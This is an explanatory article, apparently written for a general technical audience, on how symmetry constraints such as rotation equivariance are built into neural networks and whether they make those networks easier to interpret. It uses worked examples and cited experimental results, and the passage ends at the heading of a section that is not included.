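# Symmetry constraints as a route to interpretable neural networks

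## What does it mean for a network to respect a symmetry?

The architecture of an equivariant neural network guarantees that when the input changes in a certain known way, such as by a rotation, everything the network computes from that input also changes in a known way. Researchers have built such networks for image recognition, chemistry and particle physics, mostly because they can learn from less data. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, cite NequIP, a model of the forces between atoms, which outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less training data. Some researchers think the guarantee might also help people understand what goes on inside the network, because the designer knows it before training begins.

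### Why the inside of a network is hard to read

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers an input produces inside the network are called its activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of that input. A photograph can produce many thousands of activations, none of them labeled with what it represents.

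Training does not supply the labels, because it optimises for prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the root of the difficulty, because nothing in the standard procedure creates variables that people can read and that also drive the prediction. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the opacity of dense networks to pathways that are all active at once and heavily entangled. Someone who learns that a unit has the value 0.7 has therefore learned very little. People would like to find concepts instead, meaning properties that they can name and recognise, such as "round" or "striped".

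Post-hoc interpretability looks for patterns in a network after it has been trained. Researchers typically run a chosen set of examples, the probe dataset, through the network and study its activations. They may train a small second model, a probing classifier, to detect a concept in the activations. They may also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activations as sums of a few learned features, hoping that these features will be easier to name than individual units. Gao and colleagues object that such tools only approximate the network's own computation. A probing classifier can pick up a correlation that plays no part in the output, and an SAE reproduces the activations with some error. Researchers get closer to the real computation when they intervene on internal components and measure the effect, but the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an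 account of the whole model. The choice of examples is also a problem because, according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a post-hoc explanation can be a "just-so" story that happens to match the network's behaviour on one part of the possible inputs.

In built-in interpretability, also called intrinsic or ante-hoc, the designer shapes the architecture or the training so that people can read some part of the computation. Gao and colleagues propose that a method belongs in this category only if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. A concept bottleneck model meets this condition because it first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. This often reduces accuracy, because the list may leave out information that the task needs.

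In connection with symmetry constraints, "ad-hoc interpretability" means that the designer builds the interpretability in beforehand, for a known purpose. *Ad hoc* has its literal Latin sense here, "for this", rather than the everyday sense of "improvised". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that need no special intervention in their design. By that usage, an equivariant network is ante-hoc but not inherently interpretable.

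Researchers have long disagreed about how much to sacrifice for built-in interpretability. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes two camps and rejects both positions. One believes that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other believes that this restriction is unnecessary and reduces performance too much. More recently, Gao and colleagues have argued that large models can have a readable internal structure and still perform competitively. They sort existing language model designs under five principles, which do not include symmetry. The closest is what they call representational decomposability, which gives different factors of variation separate parts of the representation.

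Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, is hard to place in this division. It is post-hoc in its timing, because the work begins after training ends. But *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* counts it as a third variety, because the field assumes that the network contains a true explanation that can be extracted.

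### Symmetries, groups and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some stated property of an object unchanged. For example, an equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120-degree turn. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* uses this triangle to show why the property has to be stated. (The text is a chapter of the book that Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues first released in 2021 as *Geometric Deep Learning*.) If a computer stores the triangle as an ordered list of its three corners, the turn shuffles the list and so changes the stored data. Calling the turn a symmetry therefore means deciding that the order of the corners does not matter. Every symmetry in machine learning depends on a person making a decision of this kind.

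A four-pixel image is enough to illustrate the remaining definitions. Its top row has brightness values 9 and 2, and its bottom row has 1 and 3. Rotating the image 90 degrees clockwise gives 1 and 9 in the top row and 3 and 2 in the bottom row.

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. The four quarter-turns of a square (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the four, and each has a turn that reverses it, as 270 degrees reverses 90. The formal definition also requires a "do nothing" element, and when three transformations are combined in a given order, the result must be the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. Changing the order itself can change the result. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*,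 use the group of eight transformations that contains the quarter-turns and reflections. If the small image, with rows 9, 2 and 1, 3, is turned clockwise and then flipped left to right, its top row becomes 9, 1. If it is flipped first and then turned, its top row becomes 3, 2.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group's transformations produce. The small image has an orbit of four under quarter-turns. An image with 9 in two opposite corners and 1 in the other two has an orbit of only two, because a half-turn leaves it unchanged, and a uniformly grey image has an orbit of one.

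### Invariance and equivariance

We can compute the total brightness of the small image and a map of its bright corners. The map is itself a 2 by 2 image, with a 1 wherever the brightness exceeds 5 and a 0 elsewhere. The table lists both for each image in the orbit, with a slash between an image's top and bottom rows.

| Clockwise turn | Image | Total brightness | Map of bright corners |
|---|---|---|---|
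| 0° | 9 2 / 1 3 | 15 | 1 0 / 0 0 |
| 90° | 1 9 / 3 2 | 15 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| 180° | 3 1 / 2 9 | 15 | 0 0 / 0 1 |
| 270° | 2 3 / 9 1 | 15 | 0 0 / 1 0 |

Let x be the image, g a transformation in the group and f the computation. The total brightness is invariant, meaning it stays the same when the image turns, so f(gx) = f(x). The map of bright corners is equivariant, meaning it turns exactly as the image does, so f(gx) = g f(x).

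Mathematicians draw this equation as a rectangle, with the original image at the top left, the turned image at the top right, and each image's map of bright corners below it. A step to the right turns the image or map, and a step down computes the map. Two routes lead from the top left to the bottom right. Turning the image first gives 1 9 / 3 2, and computing its map then gives 0 1 / 0 0. Computing the map first gives 1 0 / 0 0, and turning that also gives 0 1 / 0 0. The diagram commutes when the two routes give the same result. Equivariance requires this for every possible image and every transformation in the group.

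Many computations are neither invariant nor equivariant, such as one that outputs only the brightness of the top-left pixel. It gives 9 for the original image and 1 for the turned one, so it is not invariant. An equivariant computation's output for the original image always determines its output for the turned one, and that is not true here. If the bottom-left pixel had been 6, the original image would still have given 9, but the turned image would have given 6.

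In the equation f(gx) = g f(x), g can stand for different operations on the two sides. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the example of a network that takes in a brain scan and outputs the pose of the head. Rotating the scan moves its voxels (three-dimensional pixels), while rotating the pose changes the entries of a 3 by 3 matrix. Mathematicians keep track of such differences with group representations, which assign a matrix to each transformation so that combining transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The pixels of the small image, listed clockwise from the top left, are 9, 2, 3, 1. A quarter-turn shifts the list by one place, to 1, 9, 2, 3. A 4 by 4 matrix of zeros and ones performs this shift, and its fourth power is the identity matrix because four quarter-turns return the image to its original position. The total brightness stays the same under every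 turn, so its representation assigns the number 1 to each of them. Invariance is therefore the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged.

The word "representation" has two meanings here. A network's representation of an input is its activations, while a group representation is a rule that assigns a matrix to each transformation in the group. An equivariant network involves both, because its designer has to choose a group representation for each layer's activations before training. Two activations might be separate quantities that stay fixed when the image rotates, or they might be the two coordinates of an arrow that rotates with it. The numbers could be identical in both cases, but they would change differently when the image rotates.

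Many tasks need an invariant answer, such as recognizing a teapot at any angle. The usual recipe keeps the inner layers equivariant and makes only the last step invariant. This is because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, an invariant computation loses information. It gives the same result for the original and the turned image, so nobody can tell from the result which one came in. If H stands for the equivariant layers and F for the invariant last step, then F(H(gx)) = F(gH(x)) = F(H(x)), and the whole network is invariant. Equivariant layers also remain equivariant when stacked. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) notes that designers therefore usually build these networks layer by layer, often with group convolutions, which reuse the same weights across all the transformations. However, a single layer that is not equivariant can break the equivariance of the whole network.

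A hard constraint is a symmetry that the architecture guarantees for every input. A soft constraint only encourages the symmetry, through a penalty during training or by training on transformed copies of the examples, so the network satisfies it approximately. Jegelka and Tahmasebi say that training on transformed copies is simple but does not guarantee invariance everywhere.

A representation is disentangled when it separates into parts that each track one factor of variation. Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement using groups. For example, moving an object and resizing it are independent transformations that can be done in either order. In a disentangled representation, resizing the object changes the "size" part and leaves the "position" part alone.

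### The proposal

Researchers can use symmetry for interpretability by choosing equivalences that people already understand, such as that between an object and its rotated copy, and building the network to respect them. A researcher who has worked out what some activations represent in one picture then knows, without another experiment, how they will change when the picture is rotated. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hoped that equivariant architectures would make the features and circuits of networks easier to understand. They compared equivariance to the discovery that a long computer program repeats the same function many times, so that one needs to understand it only once. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of defining interpretability itself by symmetries.

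The designer can never supply all the relevant symmetries. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives an argument for this. Swapping any two images that have the same correct label, while leaving every other image alone, is a symmetry of the task. Someone who knew all such symmetries would need only one labelled example per class and would have almost nothing left to learn. So if learning is necessary, some of the symmetries are unknown, and the constraint covers only part of what the network must learn.

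The proposal also conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most basic is that the network as built satisfies the constraint. One can prove this from the architecture, or test it by checking that both routes around the diagram give the same result. Quarter-turns of a pixel grid are exact, but a ten-degree turn requires estimating brightness between pixels, so a proven constraint may hold only approximately in practice.

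The mathematics does not guarantee that the constraint makes the representation easier to interpret. A network that outputs zero for every image is invariant but useless. Equivariance does not pick out interpretable units either. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and adjusting the group representation to match leaves the layer just as equivariant, but each new activation may mix several old ones. Researchers can only find out whether the constraint helps by trying to interpret such networks.

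The boldest claim, that a symmetry constraint makes an interpretation independent of the choice of data, is only partly right. A hard constraint covers every input, so nobody needs a probe dataset to establish it. But the equation f(gx) = g f(x) relates an image's activations only to those of other images in its orbit. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a teapot lie in different orbits under rotation, so the constraint doesn't determine how their activations compare.

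## How is a symmetry built into a network?

A designer who wants a network to respect quarter-turns can restrict its weights, change its inputs or change its training. The first two methods impose a hard constraint, while changing the training usually imposes only a soft one.

### Sharing weights

An ordinary convolutional layer already has one symmetry. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount, apart from effects at the borders. However, rotating the image does not rotate the output. For example, if the image is given a quarter-turn, a filter that responds to vertical edges will respond to edges that used to be horizontal.

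Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended weight sharing to rotations and reflections. Their group convolution applies each filter at every position and in every orientation, using the same weights. With quarter-turns, one filter produces four maps, one for each orientation. When the image rotates by a quarter-turn, each map rotates with it and moves into the next map's place, because the rotated filter produces the same values on the rotated image as the upright filter did on the original.

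The proof takes one substitution. Let x(p) be the brightness at pixel p and w the filter. For each transformation g, which combines a position and an orientation, the output at g is the sum over all pixels of x(p) w(g⁻¹p). If a transformation u moves the image, the brightness at p becomes x(u⁻¹p). Substituting p = uq turns the output at g into the sum over q of x(q) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹q), which is the original output at u⁻¹g. Moving the image therefore rearranges the outputs without changing their values, and the rearrangement depends only on u. This is a hard constraint because it holds for any image and any weights.

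Later layers receive four maps instead of one image, so their filters need four slices. Rotating such a filter means rotating each slice and also cycling the order of the slices. The usual nonlinear functions preserve the symmetry because they treat every value the same way, regardless of its position.

Cohen and Welling tested the method on handwritten digits at random angles. They replaced the convolutions in a seven-layer network, kept the number of weights about the same, and cut the error rate from 5.03% to 2.28%. The best earlier result was 3.98%. In another version, they made the features invariant after every layer by keeping only the strongest response over the four orientations. Its error rate was 3.21%, which supports the usual advice to leave invariance to the last step.

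The computation needed for group convolution grows with the number of transformations, because the layer has to go through all of them. An exact version is therefore impossible for rotation by any angle, since there are infinitely many angles. Cohen and Welling's follow-up, *Steerable CNNs* (2016), presented a more general theory, in which the designer chooses how each layer's activations change under the group. A very small layer can illustrate the choices.

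### A layer on a ring of four values

Four values x1, x2, x3 and x4 are arranged in a ring, like the pixels of the four-pixel image read clockwise. A quarter-turn moves each value one place around the ring. A linear layer computes four outputs, y1 to y4, each a weighted sum of the four inputs, so it has 16 weights.

Equivariance requires the output to turn with the input. After a quarter-turn, the value that was in place 1 is in place 2, so it must now contribute to y2 what it previously contributed to y1. The weight from x2 to y2 must therefore equal the weight from x1 to y1. By the same reasoning, the weight from x2 to y1 must equal the weight from x3 to y2, and so on around the ring, which leaves only four free weights.

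| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | a | b | c | d |
| y2 | d | a | b | c |
| y3 | c | d | a | b |
| y4 | b | c | d | a |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and multiplying by it is group convolution for the four quarter-turns. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = d = 0, each output is three times the input at the same position plus the next input, wrapping around at the end. The input 9, 2, 3, 1 gives 29, 9, 10, 12, and the turned input 1, 9, 2, 3 gives 12, 29, 9, 10, which is the first output turned the same way.

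The same four values can also be described by their sum, their alternating sum x1 − x2 + x3 − x4, and the pair (x1 − x3, x2 − x4). The original values can be recovered from these four numbers, which change much more simply when the ring turns.

| Part | Original input | Turned input | Layer's output for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Alternating sum | 9 | −9 | 18 |
| Pair | (6, 1) | (−1, 6) | (19, −3) |

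The sum stays fixed, the alternating sum changes sign, and the pair rotates as a vector in the plane. The layer multiplies the sum by a + b + c + d, here 4, and the alternating sum by a − b + c − d, here 2. It rotates and scales the pair (u, v) to give (pu + qv, pv − qu), where p = a − c and q = b − d. The layer thus still has four free numbers, one for the sum, one for the alternating sum and two for the pair.

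No choice of weights lets the layer mix these three types. Suppose the output's sum included some multiple k of the input's alternating sum. A quarter-turn of the input would reverse the sign of that term, but the output's sum has to stay the same, so k must be zero. Similarly, the output's alternating sum cannot include the input's sum, because a quarter-turn has to reverse the sign of the output's alternating sum but leaves the input's sum unchanged. The layer also cannot mix the pair with either of the other types, because a half-turn reverses the signs of both numbers in the pair and leaves the sum and the alternating sum unchanged.

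Each of the three types is an irreducible group representation, meaning that it contains no smaller nonzero subspace that the group maps to itself. For example, a quarter-turn moves every line through the centre of the pair's plane onto a different line, so the pair does not split into two numbers that transform separately. The result follows from Schur's lemma, which states that an equivariant linear map between two irreducible representations is zero unless the two are equivalent, meaning they follow the same rule after a change of coordinates.

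### Layers built from irreducible representations

Designers use Schur's lemma in the other direction. They first decide how many copies of each type a layer should hold, then put free weights only between copies of the same type. If a layer holds ten sums and five pairs, the next layer can combine sums with sums and pairs with pairs, but not sums with pairs. Xie and Smidt point out that this yields the most expressive equivariant linear layers possible. The method imposes a hard constraint and also works for continuous groups. For rotations in space, the simplest types are single numbers, which stay fixed, and arrows with three coordinates.

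The nonlinear steps need more care. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the pair (6, 1) unchanged but turns (−1, 6), the turned copy of that pair, into (0, 6), which is not a turned copy of (6, 1). According to Xie and Smidt, applying an arbitrary function to each activation separately is sure to preserve equivariance only when the group just permutes the activations, as in group convolution. Networks built from other types often multiply activations together instead. In the ring example, u² + v² is 37 both before and after the turn, while u² − v² changes sign, from 35 to −35, so it belongs to the same type as the alternating sum. Xie and Smidt also note that equivariant networks can be tricky to train.

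### Changing the input

An ordinary network is exactly invariant if its inputs are invariant. For arrows, the standard invariant input is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The arrows (3, 4) and (2, 1) have dot product 10. A quarter-turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), and the dot product is still 10. PELICAN, a network for particle physics, uses a version of the dot product from relativity theory.

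The dot products of all pairs preserve the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so the network still has information about how the parts of an object are arranged. They lose the direction the whole object points, and also its handedness, because an object and its mirror image have the same dot products. A designer who wanted only rotation symmetry therefore imposes reflection symmetry too, which matters for molecules whose mirror images behave differently in the body. Another drawback is the number of products, which is 5,050 for a hundred arrows, counting each arrow's product with itself.

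Canonicalisation moves every input into a standard pose before the network receives it. For the four-pixel image, the rule might turn the image until its brightest pixel is at the top left. All four images in the orbit then become the same image, so any network that follows is invariant. If the task needs an equivariant output, a last step turns the output back. Cohen and Welling call this pose normalisation and list it as an older route to invariance. In newer versions, a small trained network picks the pose. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, describe the resulting symmetry as exact except for errors from the pixel grid. They say the same of averaging a network's outputs over the whole orbit, which needs one run for each transformation.

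Canonicalisation can be unstable. If the top-left pixel has brightness 9 and the bottom-right one 8.9, dimming the first by 0.2 turns the standard pose upside down. The network is still exactly invariant to rotations, but it receives two almost identical images with one upside down relative to the other.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors on the training examples. A designer can add a penalty to the loss that grows when the symmetry fails. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) used half the squared distance between the network's scores for an image and for a transformed copy. They compared this penalty with shared weights and with training on transformed copies of the examples, called data augmentation.

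On handwritten digits rotated by quarter-turns, the network with shared weights classified 94.6% correctly, the one with augmentation 94.0% and the one with the penalty 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, for each image and its rotated copies. Once the maps were rotated back to a common orientation, their average similarity was 1.00 for shared weights, 0.95 for the penalty and 0.17 for augmentation. So the augmented network gave mostly correct answers at every angle but relied on different parts of the digit as the digit turned. The 0.95 is less informative than it looks because the researchers tuned the strength of the penalty to reach at least that value.

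They attribute the loss of accuracy to a side effect of the penalty. A network can give an image and its rotated copy similar scores by responding less to any change in its input, and the penalised networks were less sensitive to their inputs in general.

Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Parameter-free approximate equivariance for tasks with finite group symmetry*, apply the penalty inside the network instead. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of activations (the latent space), and a decoder, which turns the list into an answer. Their penalty penalizes departures from equivariance in the latent space, which can therefore still contain information about the pose. The penalty requires a group representation, a rule for how the activations should change when the input does.

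They first let the network learn this rule. For quarter-turns, the rule was a single matrix R, trained along with the other weights. One penalty pushed the encoding of a turned image towards R times the encoding of the original, and another pushed R⁴ towards the identity matrix. They then examined which irreducible representations R contained. They used complex numbers, which split the pair from the ring example in two, so quarter-turns have four types of irreducible representation. A quarter-turn multiplies an activation by 1, i, −1 or −i, depending on its type.

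On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three of the five runs divided the 64 latent dimensions into exactly 16 of each type, and the other two came close. Equal numbers indicate the regular representation, which has one coordinate for each transformation in the group and permutes these coordinates, as in the ring of four values. The pattern was roughly the same for digits in two typefaces, where the transformation swapped the typeface, and for handwritten digits under the six symmetries of a triangle, although two of the five triangle runs deviated noticeably.

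Ali and colleagues describe this as a preference for the regular representation, but a later version of their paper shows that much of it follows from linear algebra. The encoder maps the four turned copies of an image to four lists of activations. If none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others, a turn has to permute them, at least approximately, as the regular representation does. The paper proves that a smooth encoder with enough latent dimensions produces such lists with probability 1, unless its design makes them impossible. The preference also depends on the starting point. When training began with R close to the identity matrix, too many latent dimensions stayed fixed under the transformation.

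The final method fixes R in advance as copies of the regular representation, which adds no trained weights. The loss is half the usual loss on the original example, plus half the usual loss on a transformed copy, plus an adjustable multiple of the latent penalty. The table gives the results from the paper's first version. The first six rows show the percentage classified correctly, and the last two show prediction error, where lower is better.

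| Task | Plain network with augmentation | Same network with latent penalty | Best other symmetry method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, quarter-turns | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Two digits, reflections | 93.8 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| Two digits, both | 80.0 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
| Lung nodules in 3D scans | 87.9 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Synapses in 3D images | 76.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Organs in 3D scans | 63.2 | 64.2 | 94.0 |
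| Smoke, later frames | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Smoke, new simulations | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The gain over augmentation alone is about one percentage point on most of the classification tasks. It is largest for the pairs of digits that could each be rotated and reflected separately. The largest competing network, used on the 3D scans, had about 150 times as many weights. Results on the organ task were poor because augmentation itself lowered the score, and the plain network reached 92.0% without it. Organs in scans have a usual orientation, which probably helps distinguish a left kidney from a right one.

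A hard constraint, which unlike a soft one allows no exceptions to the symmetry, did worst on some of these tasks. Smoke rises, so its motion is only approximately symmetric under rotation, and one strictly equivariant network had an error of 1.05 on later frames, compared with 0.81 for a plain network without augmentation. Another strict network classified fewer than half of the digit pairs correctly, probably because rotating the whole image by 180 degrees swaps the two digits, so a network invariant to that rotation cannot tell 35 from 53.

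Penalties also leave behind some of the information they were meant to remove. In a separate test, Ali and colleagues penalised a network for any difference between the latent activations of an image and those of its rotated copies. A simple linear classifier could still identify the rotation from the small differences that remained. Its accuracy on new images was 60.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

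### Inputs unlike the training data

Shared weights, layers built from irreducible representations, dot products and canonicalisation all guarantee the symmetry for any input, including random noise, but not that the output is correct. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to quarter-turns will assign a shoe the same digit in all four orientations.

Augmentation does not guarantee this, even for small departures from the training data. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common kinds of network on digits in eight orientations, but left out the upright pose of one digit. All three did considerably worse on the missing pose than on other new images, although they had been trained on every other digit in that pose. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did,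 because the missing pose then had closer neighbours in the training set. Perin and Deny conclude that these networks extend what they have learned to similar images and have no mechanism for applying a symmetry to a new class.

Moskalev and colleagues tested a larger change in the data by gradually blending their digits into pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly with even a little blending. The invariance learned with the penalty held up about as well as that from shared weights, although accuracy on rotated images fell more with the penalty. This stability was observed in experiments but is not guaranteed, and the network's weak response to changes of any kind may partly explain it.

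Gerken and Kessel ran the test in the opposite direction. They trained networks on images of clothing, showed them digits, and counted how many rotated copies of each digit the networks labeled the same as the original.

| Method | Quarter-turns (out of 4) | Turns of 45° (out of 8) | Turns of 22.5° (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, 100 networks averaged | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
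| Equivariant layers | 4 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalisation | 4 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The hard methods are exact for quarter-turns. For finer turns, estimating brightness between pixels introduces errors, and for turns of 22.5°, canonicalisation does no better than a single network trained with augmentation.

A proof by Gerken and Kessel explains why the average of 100 networks does well. If many infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and train on every transformed copy of the data, their average prediction is exactly equivariant for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data. Nordenfors and Flinth showed in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) that the result does not depend on infinite width. But it applies only to the average. In one of Gerken and Kessel's physics tasks, large averages deviated from invariance by about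 0.8% on unfamiliar inputs, while the individual networks deviated by 82%. A researcher who examined the inside of one of those networks could not count on finding the symmetry there.

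## Why should a symmetric network be easier to read?

A symmetry constraint makes a network easier to read only if it leaves people with less to work out. Researchers have given three reasons to expect that it will. The network may have fewer distinct features, have fewer meaningless ones, and represent different properties of the input separately.

### One template for many neurons

The idea that a symmetric network would have fewer distinct features came from studying a network without the constraint. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Its designers had built in only shift symmetry, yet many of its neurons were transformed copies of one another. For example, ten neurons detect curves, each in a different orientation. When researchers rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, the neuron for the next orientation became active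 instead. Rotating the image therefore had nearly the same effect as reordering the neurons, a property called approximate equivariance.

The network contains many such families. Line detectors repeat after a half-turn, because a line looks the same upside down, and detectors of hatched textures repeat after a quarter-turn. Circle detectors come in different sizes, usually in different layers, and colour detectors come in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

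The connections between neurons repeat too. Four curve detectors in one layer, a quarter-turn apart, connect to four more in a later layer through 16 sets of weights. Olah and colleagues found that an early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, and that the spatial pattern of the weights rotates along with the detectors. If the symmetry were exact, the 16 sets would contain only four different patterns, one for each angle between an early and a later detector. This is the same reduction as in the ring of four values, from 16 weights to four. With 16 orientations, there would be 16 patterns to understand instead of 256.

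Researchers have to search through the neurons to find these natural families. Some members are missing, and others have slightly different connections. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found some of the missing members by training sparse autoencoders on the early layers. Several of the autoencoders' features responded to curves in orientations that no single neuron covered. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. The combined feature weakened when Gorton increased the penalty that keeps most features inactive, so it may have been an artefact of the autoencoder. These are selected examples, but they suggest that some families are more complete among combinations of neurons than among single neurons.

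This also matters when the symmetry is built in. An equivariant architecture forces the copies to match exactly, but it does not prevent each copy from responding to several unrelated things. If one unit responds to both curves and car wheels, its rotated copies will all have the same problem.

A program can also do some of the searching. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton made 32 versions of each image, using 16 rotations with and without a reflection, and recorded the activations at matching points in one layer of InceptionV1. A variant of the sparse autoencoder then learned to predict all 32 sets of activations from the original image's set. Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, and rotating the feature reorders the blocks, so a program can check whether any two features are transformed copies of each other. On a two-dimensional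 map, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed earlier and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Comparing the blocks within a feature also reveals its own symmetry. For example, a line feature matched itself after a half-turn, while a curve feature did so only after a full turn.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network with the symmetry built in. They modelled it loosely on InceptionV1, but forced half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to one they knew well, they found detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp curves that stick out (which they call divots), and fur parting in a particular direction. All four families also exist in InceptionV1.

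They considered this a successful prediction, and it does make it less likely that they had imagined the families in the original network. It is weaker evidence that symmetry helps interpretability. They did not measure whether the new network was easier to understand. They also made no attempt to tune it, and described its accuracy as "abysmal". A network that classifies photographs that badly may lack the features that are hardest to interpret.

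Later work indicates that the constraint doesn't have to make a network less accurate. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built the eight rotations and reflections of a square into vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process a list of activations for each. On ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones, and the largest ones needed about 40% less arithmetic. They need less because, by Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map never mixes different types of irreducible representation. Mapping eight activations to eight others therefore takes 12 multiplications instead of 64. However, the networks that needed 40% less arithmetic are equivariant only in their earlier layers. In the later layers, one version uses invariant features and the other drops the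 symmetry.

Zaheer, Moon and Park (2026), in *REViT-v2*, reported 79.3% accuracy on the same photographs for an equivariant transformer with 18 million weights. A plain transformer with 22 million weights, trained on rotated and flipped copies, reached 72.1%. This comparison overstates the benefit of symmetry, because the equivariant network also had convolutions and a multistage design that the plain one lacked. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, compared networks with equal numbers of weights and also found signs that the equivariant ones were more accurate, though they call their results preliminary.

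The more efficient design makes individual units harder to read. In the network that Olah and colleagues trained, a rotation moves a unit's activation to another unit, so each unit can be a recognisable detector at a particular angle. Quick ViTs instead store the activations as irreducible parts. The activations of eight transformed copies of a detector become four single numbers and two pairs. Each number is a weighted sum over the copies, like the sum and alternating sum in the ring example. To find a curve detector, a reader would first have to convert these numbers back with a fixed matrix. Whether one template explains many units therefore depends on which group representation the designer chose.

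Olah and colleagues point out that an ordinary convolutional network already needs only one neuron for a feature that a brain repeats in tens of thousands of positions. They suggest that the right equivariant architecture might make early vision simpler by another order of magnitude, changing the task of understanding it from "possible with effort" to "easily achievable". Their experiment did not test this prediction.

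Suppose a layer has 320 units, half of them invariant and half in sets of 16 rotated copies. A researcher has to understand 160 invariant units and 10 families, or 170 things instead of 320. A tenfold saving is possible only if nearly all the units belong to large families. Olah and colleagues think such a saving is realistic in early vision, where the vast majority of features seem to vary by rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these. But where features come only in mirror-image pairs, as many do in the middle layers, the saving is at most a factor of two.

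### Coordinates that depend on the axes

Having fewer features would be less useful if the remaining ones had no meaning. A quarter-turn takes the arrow (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which changes its x-coordinate from 3 to −4 but leaves its length at 5. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, the x-coordinate alone depends as much on that choice as on the arrow.

*PELICAN* (Bogatskiy, Miller and colleagues, 2022) argues for symmetry constraints in particle physics. The inputs to its network are the energies and momenta of particles, which depend on how the observer is moving, while a particle's mass does not. For example, in units where the speed of light is 1, a particle with energy 5 and momentum 3 has mass 4, because mass squared is energy squared minus momentum squared (25 − 9 = 16). An observer moving along with the particle measures energy 4 and momentum 0, but calculates the same mass. An ordinary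 network treats energy and the components of momentum as separate numbers, so it could learn a rule that has no meaning independent of the observer. The paper concludes that such networks do not give physically interpretable models.

By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear layer cannot turn an arrow's coordinates into an invariant number, just as the layer on the ring could not mix the pair with the sum. It therefore cannot output the x-coordinate alone as an invariant number, although a nonlinear layer can output the arrow's length.

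Bogatskiy and colleagues note, however, that the x-coordinate becomes a legitimate feature if the input also contains the arrow (1, 0). It is then the dot product of the two arrows, which stays the same when both turn together. It also has a clear meaning, because it measures how far the first arrow extends along the second. So a designer who wants a network to use the direction of gravity, for example, can supply that direction as a second arrow.

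An equivariant layer still has to store an arrow as two coordinates, and a researcher who examines only one of them will get a result that depends on the choice of axes. But the designer knows which coordinates belong together, so the researcher can examine them as a pair.

A feature can also depend on the axes and still be easy to understand. A neuron that detects curves opening upwards depends on which way is up, yet curve detectors are among the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. An equivariant network can contain such a detector as long as it also contains the rotated copies. The argument therefore rules out treating one detector in the set as invariant, but it doesn't rule out meaningless features.

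Invariance also doesn't make a feature meaningful. The length of an arrow is invariant, but so is any function of that length, such as its sine. PELICAN receives only invariant dot products, but its layers can combine them in many ways, and people have no names for most of the results. The 2022 paper tested how accurately the network identified and reconstructed particles, not whether physicists could interpret its activations.

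### A separate part for each factor

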